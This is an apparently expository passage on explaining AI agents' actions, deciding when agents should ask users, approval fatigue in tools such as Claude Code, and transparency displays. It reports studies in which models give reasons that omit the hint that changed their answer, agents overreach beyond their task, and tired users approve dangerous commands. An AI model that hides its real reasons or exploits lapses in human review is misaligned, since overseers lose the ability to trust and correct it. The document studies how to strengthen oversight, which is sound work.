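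People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people given full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people given no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Since the study treated both systems as trustworthy, its results can't show whether any of these explanations would help someone reject a wrong action. Asking people which explanation they like wouldn't show this either. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations users considered good did not necessarily help them.

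### Turning an execution trace into a short account

An agent built on a language model has no goal-plan tree and usually no explicit planning model, but it does leave an execution trace. The obvious approach is to ask a language model to summarize the trace. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a more controlled method and compares it with this approach.

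Their framework first divides the trace into steps and labels each entry by type, such as a tool's output or the agent's own reflection, which separates what the agent wrote from what the outside world returned. The framework also splits the user's request into requirements that a reader could check one by one. In the aquarium task, one requirement would be to find the youth price.

A language model then goes through the steps and proposes answers to two questions about each requirement: whether the agent's next action treated it as settled, and what evidence there was for it by that point. Each answer must cite a place in the trace, and ordinary code rejects any citation that points to nothing or to the wrong type of entry. The code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent went ahead without any evidence, the code labels the requirement "ungrounded". If a web page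 supplied the answer and the agent acted as though it hadn't, the label is "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model turns the resulting structured step report into a sentence or two per step and a short summary, under instructions to add nothing that is not in the report.

The labels could expose the aquarium agent's guess, but they could also miss it, because the framework counts the agent's own notes as internal evidence. If the agent had written "the youth price is about $20" before doing the sum, the requirement could be labelled "self grounded", which the framework groups with the cases where behaviour and evidence agree. It matters a great deal to users whether a price came from the aquarium or from the agent's notes, so a consumer product should display that label as a warning.

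Vineis and colleagues ran the framework on 548 traces of agents answering research questions. For 32 of them, an annotator also built the step report by hand. The framework's reports reproduced 82% of the annotator's entries on average. When the same language model filled in the same form in one go, it reproduced 6%. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring, which counted a whole entry as wrong if one detail was wrong. The framework scored only 64% on traces from an outside agent that did not show its tool calls explicitly, so the quality of the explanation depends on the quality of the log.

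Human raters also judged all 32 of the framework's short narratives at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with about half of those the model wrote directly from the trace. They gave 97% of the framework's narratives a positive overall rating, compared with 22% of the direct summaries in one of the paper's tallies and 31% in another. The direct method produced no usable summary for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts.

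A language model acting as judge gave 83% of the direct summaries a positive overall rating, while people gave only 22% of them one. A company that relied on such a judge to check its explanations could easily approve fluent but inaccurate ones. The judge did better when it could compare narratives with the framework's step report, flagging 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful.

The human sample covers only 12 questions, and none of the tasks involved buying or changing anything. Vineis and colleagues did not test whether readers of the narratives catch more errors, and they say the framework is not meant to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

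### What a log can and cannot establish

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning in that evaluation than in the BDI example. A narrative that matches the trace accurately reports what the agent did and wrote, but it may still be wrong about why. A language model produces its stated reasons in the same way as its answers, and nothing guarantees that they describe the process that led to the action. Sado and colleagues make a similar point about post-hoc explanations in general, which software can generate without following the reasoning behind the decision.

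Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasons match what influenced its answer. They plant a cue in its instructions, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct, and ask the same question with and without it, so they know when the hint has changed the answer. In many such cases, the model gives a plausible argument for its new answer and never mentions the hint. Stated reasons can still affect behavior, because a model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so a plan it writes down can shape what it does next. But a user can't tell from the text alone which reasons mattered. Vineis and colleagues cite a warning that showing people a model's step-by-step reasoning can create an illusion of explainability.

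In the aquarium task, a good log would settle some claims and leave others open.

| Claim | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|
| The agent opened the ticket page | Yes, if the browser recorded the visit |
| The page showed no youth price | Yes, if the log kept the page's content |
| The agent used $20 in its calculation | Yes |
| The agent wrote that it was estimating because it had found no price | Yes, but only that it wrote this |
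| The missing price is what caused it to estimate | No |
| It would have used the resident price if it had known where the family lives | No |

Even the first few rows depend on who kept the record. The pizza agent's log listed three items when the cart held two, so the website's record is better evidence of what happened than the agent's log.

Supporting either of the last two claims takes an experiment. A developer could run the task again with the youth price visible on the page. If the agent then used the real price nearly every time, the missing price was probably the cause. The developer would need more than one rerun, because a language model can act differently on the same input, and repeating a task that spends money requires a simulated website. Most products can't do this each time a user asks a question, but their developers can still word explanations carefully. The log can support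 the statement "The agent found no youth price on the pages it opened, and used $20." "The agent used $20 because that is typical for aquariums" repeats the agent's own account of its reasons, and the interface should present it as such.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an explanation can satisfy the user without being true, even when it comes from a planner, where the true reasons are available. Their method therefore allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, the search could return a false statement because it makes the plan look best. They compare such a statement to a white lie.

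### When several components produced the behaviour

A faithful account of one component can still mislead people about the whole system. Suppose the delivery robot's camera software had misclassified a parked trolley as a barrier. "The direct corridor is closed" would accurately describe the planner's input but omit the camera software's error.

Winikoff describes a more serious case, in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The system answers that there was a car close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. There might be a reasonable explanation for what each part of the system did. The sensing component detected an obstacle but ruled out braking because of the car behind. The component that applies driving rules ruled out changing lanes, and the planner selected slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option.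 The investigator has to ask further about the second half of the answer to learn that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because packages hid part of the person's body.

Winikoff proposes giving each component its own explainer, since a method that suits a planner won't suit an image classifier. Each component also gets a "black box" that records the details its explainer will need. The user has a single interface, which passes questions to the explainers and leaves out what the user already knows. Answers come in parts that the user can ask about separately, with links wherever one component relied on another. For the delivery robot, "the corridor is closed" would link to the camera image, where the user could see the trolley. Other designs, such as the one in Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, let the user and the agent compare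 their versions of events until they find a difference.

The proposal is a design, without a working system or a user study, and Winikoff lists several unsolved problems. The interface has to determine which component to query. Labelling every action with the component that chose it works for "why did you turn left?", but not when several components shared the decision. Questions about what the system did not do are harder. To answer "why didn't you stop?", the black boxes must have recorded the alternatives that each component evaluated, or the explainers must be able to rerun the components with different inputs. Recording everything takes a lot of storage, and in a lawsuit someone may have a motive to alter the record. It is also unclear what the interface should tell the user when no component returns a meaningful answer, or when more than one does.

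## Deciding when the agent should ask the user

An agent can prevent some mistakes, and the need to explain them, by asking the user before it acts. It can ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you live in Washington State?", to learn the user's wishes or circumstances. In a plan review, the agent shows the steps it intends to take so that the user can change them before work starts. In an approval prompt, it asks permission to take one particular action, such as buying four annual passes. Some products combine these requests. Magentic-UI offers both plan editing and approval prompts, and some spreadsheet assistants let users edit the work step by step.

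| Request | What the user needs in order to answer well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Knowledge of their own wishes and circumstances | The agent makes an assumption without registering it as one, so it never asks |
| Plan review | The ability to spot a wrong or missing step before there are any results | A flawed plan looks right, or the user spoils a good one |
| Approval prompt | The ability to spot an error in the action itself | The user approves out of habit |

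A parent can answer the question about Washington from memory, but to approve the purchase responsibly, the parent would have to check the prices, the children's ages and the residency box.

According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents at the time typically worked from start to finish and left the user to inspect the final result. Some let users interrupt but gave no guidance on when checking was worthwhile.

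### A rule for interrupting

Whether a request is worth making depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, L the loss if it does, r the chance that the user catches the mistake if asked, and c the cost of the interruption in time and annoyance. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L, but the user pays c every time. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

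p(1 − r)L + c < pL,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c.

As an invented example, suppose an agent is about to place a nonrefundable $200 order that has a 2% chance of being wrong, and answering a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If the user reads prompts carefully and catches 60% of mistakes, the prompt saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $200 = $2.40 on average, so it is worth showing. If the user approves prompts out of habit and catches only 10%, it saves 40 cents and isn't worth the interruption. The prompt breaks even when the user catches 12.5% of mistakes.

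The catch rate also depends on how often the agent asks. If an extra prompt about something trivial makes the user a little less attentive, so that the catch rate r for the $200 order drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the user loses another 40 cents on average per order of this kind. A designer who judges each prompt separately will miss this cost and add too many prompts.

Under the rule, a clarifying question is often worth more than an approval prompt, even when less money is at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has a 50% chance of guessing the family's residency wrong, which would cost them $10, and that the parent answers correctly 95% of the time. Asking the parent saves $4.75 on average, nearly twice as much as asking the attentive user to approve the $200 order. The parent already knows where they live, whereas a user who approves an order has to find the mistake.

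The agent should ask about preferences early, since it will have to redo the comparison if it learns about residency afterwards. It can usually wait to ask for permission until just before the action that the user can't reverse. Putting passes in a cart costs nothing, so the agent can ask at the payment page, when the user can see exactly what they would be buying.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

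To apply the rule, an agent must estimate p, but language models can be confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask that doesn't rely on the model's confidence being accurate. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

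The language model first proposes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives a probability f(x, y) for each option y in situation x. KnowNo turns these probabilities into a decision using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers:

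1. The developer collects N example situations, labels the correct option in each, and chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε.
2. For each example, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is q.
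4. In a new situation, it keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}.

If C(x) contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

For example, with 400 examples and an acceptable failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st lowest score. Suppose that this score is 0.8, so the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.05, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking. (The probabilities and the value of q are invented.)

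The method guarantees that the correct option will be in the set at least 1 − ε of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is overconfident, because its mistakes on the examples raise q and lower the threshold, so the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence. They also calibrate a little more strictly than the formula requires, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.

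In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person, but the model had information about only some of that person's preferences. The target success rate was 75%. With KnowNo, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. However, it asked at least once in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw probabilities, asked in every trial and at 72% of steps. Even with KnowNo's fewer questions, someone at home might find the robot tiresome.

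The guarantee also depends on conditions that a home may not meet:

- New situations must resemble the calibration examples statistically. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a family's kitchen.
- The model's text description must include the relevant objects. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the robot may see nothing to ask about.
- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. In a test in an office kitchen with a target of 85%, it selected an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.
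- The user must answer correctly. The robot in the office kitchen asked for help in 67% of trials, so if users got one answer in ten wrong, the success rate could fall by nearly seven percentage points.

KnowNo deals with p in the interruption rule, but assumes that r is 1 and ignores L. It counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure, the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so a robot could meet its target while failing more often in rare, dangerous ones. A developer could set a lower ε for tasks that might start a fire, but the robot would then ask more questions.

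KnowNo also works only if the relevant uncertainty appears among the options. An agent comparing aquarium tickets might list "open the ticket page" and "search for discounts" as possible next steps, but not "assume that the family lives outside Washington". To catch that assumption, the developer would have to make residency one of the choices the model considers.

### What happens when users review plans and steps

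Reviewing a plan seems like a good way to catch missing assumptions before they cause trouble. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and the tasks were simulated, so no real money was at risk.

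The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it. Separately, about half could supervise the plan's execution, approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action themselves. For the others, the agent carried out the plan automatically. The initial plans for the alarms, flights and trip were correct, while those for the currency exchange, credit card and repair had flaws.

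Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, they trusted the correct plans about 87% of the time but distrusted the flawed ones only about 13%. These figures are analogous to a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate, though they measure stated trust rather than behaviour. Across all six tasks, about half the judgements were right, the same score someone would get by trusting every plan.

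Editing did not significantly improve these judgements for any task, and it made them worse for the alarm task. He et al. suggest that the plans misled users because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The planning was really challenging, and I mostly left the default plans".

Involving users had mixed effects on the results:

| Task | Type of involvement | Correct results without it | Correct results with it |
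|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Editing the plan | 0% | 10–13% |
| Alarms | Editing the plan | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Trip to Japan | Supervising execution | 6% and 3% | 23% and 22% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. To fix this, users had to remember a rule from the tutorial about the format of plans. Someone who knows all about exchanging money could easily miss the problem. Users who noticed the missing transaction during execution could not go back and add a step.

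In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the user's request. Users could catch this by comparing the itinerary with their request, without knowing how the agent works. Even so, more than three quarters of the trips went wrong. Averaged over all six tasks, involving users in planning or execution did not significantly change the share of correct results.

The alarms show a cost that the interruption rule leaves out, because users sometimes spoil correct work. Let f be the chance that a user who is asked about a correct action changes it for the worse, and H the resulting loss. Asking then pays only when

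p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H.

In the invented example of the $200 order, suppose that users spoil one correct order in ten, at a cost of $20 each. This raises the cost of asking by $1.96, to $2.46. Even the attentive user, who saves $2.40 by catching mistakes, would then be slightly better off without the prompt.

People who took part in both planning and execution also reported a higher mental load, and those who took part in either stage were less confident about that stage. Participants did not become better at telling good results from bad ones, as they might have if their confidence had fallen most when the agent was wrong.

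Of 717 attempts with a high-quality plan, 235 still failed, mostly because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or produced an invalid action. Users would miss these errors if a product asked them to approve a plan and then ran unsupervised.

### How approval becomes a habit

Approval prompts can catch errors that appear during execution, but people may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans they saw. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably safe. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users don't automatically accept everything the agent shows them.

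Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If those rates applied to the invented $200 order, a prompt would save 68 cents early on and 20 cents later, which is less than the 50 cents it costs.

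The company published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. The company also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so part of the decline may have occurred because people who clicked quickly got through more prompts before seeing it.

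People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Prompts showed 34 participants seven actions each that went beyond the agent's task. They approved 40.3% of these actions, so they stopped about 60%. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of bad action, so they don't show why the catch rates differ so much. Given that difference, a designer can't assume a typical value of r and has to measure it for each product.

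The same experiment tested whether people could avoid prompts by writing their own permission rules in advance. In the initial sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions as they came up. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result makes sense, though, because someone who writes a rule has to foresee what the agent might do wrong.

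Prompts can also fail because they lack the information users need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

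A parent would have a similar problem with a prompt that said only "Submit order?" A better one might say, "Buy four non-resident passes? I estimated the youth price, and you can't get a refund." This gives the parent two assumptions to check and makes clear that the purchase is final. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since people may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An agent that learned from those clicks could stop asking because of approvals the user gave with little thought.

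### From approving each step to watching the work

Users with more experience of an agent seem to supervise it differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code when its default setting required them to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

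Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every action to stepping in when something needs attention. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The study counted interruptions but did not measure how many of the agent's errors people caught or missed. It also mostly concerned software engineers, who can often test the agent's work by running it. Someone who asks an agent to interpret an insurance policy can't test the answer that way.

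The study also recorded why the agent stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval or confirmation in 11%. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. A good question from the agent earlier might have prevented some of these, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself classified the stops and interruptions.

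In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before such actions would interrupt rarely enough that its user might still read the prompts. The 0.8% figure also relies on Claude's classification, and a shopping assistant would presumably take irreversible actions more often than a coding agent.

### Does oversight wear people down?

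Mitchell and colleagues see a more basic problem than badly timed prompts. They apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeated approvals tire people, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign of accuracy. Experts' skills fade, and a beginner who delegates the work may never acquire them.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system is working well. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals could make the agent produce more summaries and plans like these, and the next version's output would be even easier to approve without thinking.

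Parts of this argument have stronger evidence than the whole. Anthropic's test is consistent with attention falling during a session, and the research on automation described earlier supports the concern about monitoring. The claim about lasting skill loss relies on studies of other kinds of AI use, early findings and self-reports. For example, the paper cites initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. This doesn't show that a year with a web assistant makes someone worse at catching its mistakes. The paper also doesn't test the feedback loop, which remains a hypothesis.

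The paper groups its remedies into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question about what their approval assumes |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about decisions that need human judgement, and groups related actions for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The system tracks whether reviews get faster while approvals stay constant, or plants known errors to see whether users catch them |
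| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is flagging |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise, face no pressure to approve, and don't benefit from the output they are checking |

Many of these remedies assume an employer. A company can rotate its reviewers or separate the person who checks a purchase from the person who wants it, but a parent at home is both. Monitoring a user's attention would also be intrusive, and the paper warns that it is a form of surveillance at work. The most practical remedies for consumer products are in the first two categories. For instance, before showing its own figure, the agent could ask the parent roughly what they expect four passes to cost, which would make a bad estimate easier to notice. The extra effort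 might annoy people, and the paper cites evidence that users may like a system less when it reduces overreliance.

The paper also argues against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It says that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work continues. Better explanations and logs would help, according to the paper, but would not solve the problem, because they still depend on the user's attention, which long sessions use up.

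Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the shift towards watching and interrupting. In its February study, it argues against rules that make people approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The interruption rule supports this when the catch rate is low. Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for approval of every action either. Their decision-design remedies would reserve people's attention for fewer, more important choices. They and Anthropic disagree mainly over how much of the job to give back to software.

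In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. An automatic classifier now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the company's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans, which brings the change to people who don't write code.

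An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, objects that users may have little or no control over it. The reviewer also checks for only some kinds of mistakes. A classifier that screens for destructive actions might approve an order for four non-resident passes from the aquarium's real website, paid for with the parent's own card. But the order is wrong if the family lives in Seattle, which the agent could have learned by asking one question before it compared prices.

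## Choosing how much to show while the agent works

While the agent compares prices, the designer can show the parent a spinning icon, a running list of every page and click, or something in between. Most research on this choice comes from military and industrial settings, where people supervise drones, robots and power plants. It tests whether they use an agent's advice better when they can see more of what it is based on. The results are fairly encouraging for speed and for accepting good advice, but much less so for catching mistakes.

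### The three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in a 2014 report of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The model sets out three levels of information that an agent would have to display to support the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and anticipating). *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) summarises the levels as the agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions (level 1), the reasoning behind them (level 2), and the projected outcomes with their uncertainty (level 3). A display that shows a higher level normally shows the lower ones too.

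The military examples in this table come from a simulator that van de Merwe and colleagues describe. The aquarium examples are invented.

| Level | What the user learns | Military simulator | Aquarium agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to achieve | A battery indicator, and a numbered icon for the next waypoint | "Comparing day tickets with annual passes. Now reading the ticket page." |
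| 2 | Why | A clock symbol, meaning that the agent is giving priority to time | "Using $20 per child because I found no youth price." |
| 3 | What will happen, and how sure the agent is | A red box beside the clock for an expected delay, and a light red border for uncertainty | "Passes should save you money, but less if the real youth price is below $20." |

Displays at all three levels can be based on a false belief. If the agent wrongly assumes that the family lives outside Washington, a level 3 display will present the wrong projected savings clearly.

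The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that researchers had interpreted the model differently, so "level 2" in one experiment might resemble "level 3" in another. A designer can use the levels as a checklist of what to consider showing, but a result for one level 2 display won't necessarily hold for another.

### Seventeen experiments, sorted by the user's job

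Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. Only 17 studies met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. Nine were military, and eight used the SAT model. The results depended partly on the participants' task.

| The participant's job | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
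|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most studies that measured them, but mixed results for speed | Measured in one study, with conflicting results | No change |
| Supervise the agent and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better, with one clear exception | Improved or unchanged | Mostly lower |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Rarely measured, because participants had nothing to do | Improved in some studies | Mixed |

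The results in the first row conflict because the study measured awareness in two ways. One measure showed a benefit and the other did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the second measure captured people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

The exception in the second row comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components. The screens showed its activity next to the relevant pump or valve, and other displays and spoken messages gave further detail. Operators responded faster to problems and found the task less complex. In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays listed its past and current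 activities, its next steps and any alerts. These displays brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant systems less.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't watch both the agent and the plant, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The experiments also differed in how much the automation did, so the position of the display may not fully explain the results. Still, many web agents have the same layout, with a running log on one side of the screen and the browser on the other. A user who reads the log may miss what is happening on the page. Marking the estimated price where it appears in the comparison would probably be safer.

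Adding information can also make people check less. In one of the studies of proposals, airline pilots evaluated an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to another airport, and they verified the suggestions less often when the planner was more transparent. Less checking saves time when the suggestions are good, but the review's summary doesn't separate good suggestions from bad ones.

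The review counts how many results went in each direction instead of estimating an average effect, because the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently. The studies' sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people.

### Choosing a vehicle with the agent's workings on display

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied proposals in more depth, using variations on one task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students sent uncrewed vehicles on 200 simulated missions. For each mission, they chose between two vehicles that differed in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The screen showed a weight for each factor, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. A map showed hazards such as rain, and a hazard on a vehicle's path changed one of its scores.

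A program called the Recommender labelled one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B, and participants had up to 25 seconds to choose. Plan A was the better choice 75% of the time. In the other cases, the Recommender had missed a hazard, miscalculated its effect, or both. Participants knew that the advice was only "reasonably reliable" and learned after each mission whether it had been right.

Everyone completed 100 missions with each of two displays:

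- The low-transparency display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor, with taller table rows for heavier weights.
- The high-transparency display added which vehicle the Recommender thought better on each factor. It also added bar graphs of the calculated scores, with a symbol for every hazard the Recommender had included and the amount it had added or subtracted.

If the Recommender overlooked some rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Participants could therefore catch every mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

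| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(The original article printed the two hit rates the wrong way round in one table, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) note in *Correction*.)

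All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. By the accuracy formula given earlier, overall accuracy was 82.5% with the low-transparency display and 86.5% with the high-transparency one. Nearly all of that gain came from participants accepting good advice more often. They accepted bad advice about seven times per 100 missions with either display.

The fuller display improved participants' sensitivity, meaning their overall ability to tell good advice from bad. But it also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender. This bias helped when the advice was right, but cancelled out the benefit of greater sensitivity when the advice was wrong.

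Participants first completed 20 practice missions without advice. They chose correctly in 83% of them and took about 14 seconds on each. Advice with the low-transparency display therefore made them faster but no more accurate, even though they had more practice by then.

### Do confidence labels help?

About half the students also saw a label saying that the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" in its advice. The researchers told them these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was in fact right that often. A real agent's labels are unlikely to be so accurate.

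Even so, the labels made no overall difference. Students with labels had a hit rate of 89% and a correct-rejection rate of 72%, compared with 88% and 73% for students without them. Within the group that had labels, though, people clearly paid attention to them:

| Label | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |

The labels changed which errors people made but didn't reduce errors overall. People became more careful with "somewhat confident" advice, but also rejected more of it when it was right. They were more willing to follow "highly confident" advice, including when it was wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the high-transparency display more closely and so use it better, but they found no sign of this.

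Other research on confidence displays has had mixed results. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw an aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias when deciding how to deal with ice on an aircraft. The difference from the Recommender result may come from how often each aid was right when it was less confident. The pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting its advice was usually the right decision. The Recommender was still right 60% of the time when it was "somewhat confident", so a student who checked nothing would do better to accept its advice. A label like that can help only if it leads people to check. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on collision problems, also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside the aid's recommendations.

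Graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" instead of a plain alarm, have helped people doing two tasks at once. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that busy people may depend more on such cues because they have less time to check. That could apply to a parent who is cooking while the agent works, but the participants in their study had no second task.

Another weakness of a confidence label on the savings figure is that it would cover only what the agent had considered, which may not include where the family lives. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn about cases where the automation has missed some information or has no access to it. Flagging the uncertain item itself, such as the estimated youth price, would be more useful. Some vehicle experiments tried messages like this, such as a note that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was uncertain. These messages could help when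 combined with a high-transparency display, but the benefit Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft mention is again a higher hit rate.

### Why people still accept wrong advice

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) supports the 2024 result by combining six experiments that used the vehicle task. On average, higher transparency made people faster, raised the hit rate and improved sensitivity. It did not raise the correct-rejection rate, and it increased the bias towards agreeing.

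In *Effect of Automation Transparency in the Management of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), more transparency increased automation bias, lowered the correct-rejection rate and left people less able to tell good advice from bad, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. Van de Merwe and colleagues also cite this experiment, but they say that none of the studies they reviewed reported a decline in decision accuracy. The two accounts may differ because they use different measures or comparisons from the experiment.

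The design of the vehicle display suggests one reason for the pattern. The fuller display saves users work when the advice is right, but they still have to do most of the checking themselves when it is wrong. For correct advice, the graph shows a complete and consistent case that users can confirm at a glance. But the graph also looks complete when the Recommender has overlooked some rain. To catch the error, the user has to find the rain on the map, work out which vehicle it affects and notice that the graph lacks a symbol. The display may also mark the wrong vehicle as "better" and outline its bar in green.

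Likewise, a breakdown of the aquarium savings would let the parent quickly check the multiplication, but it would not draw attention to the missing question of residency.

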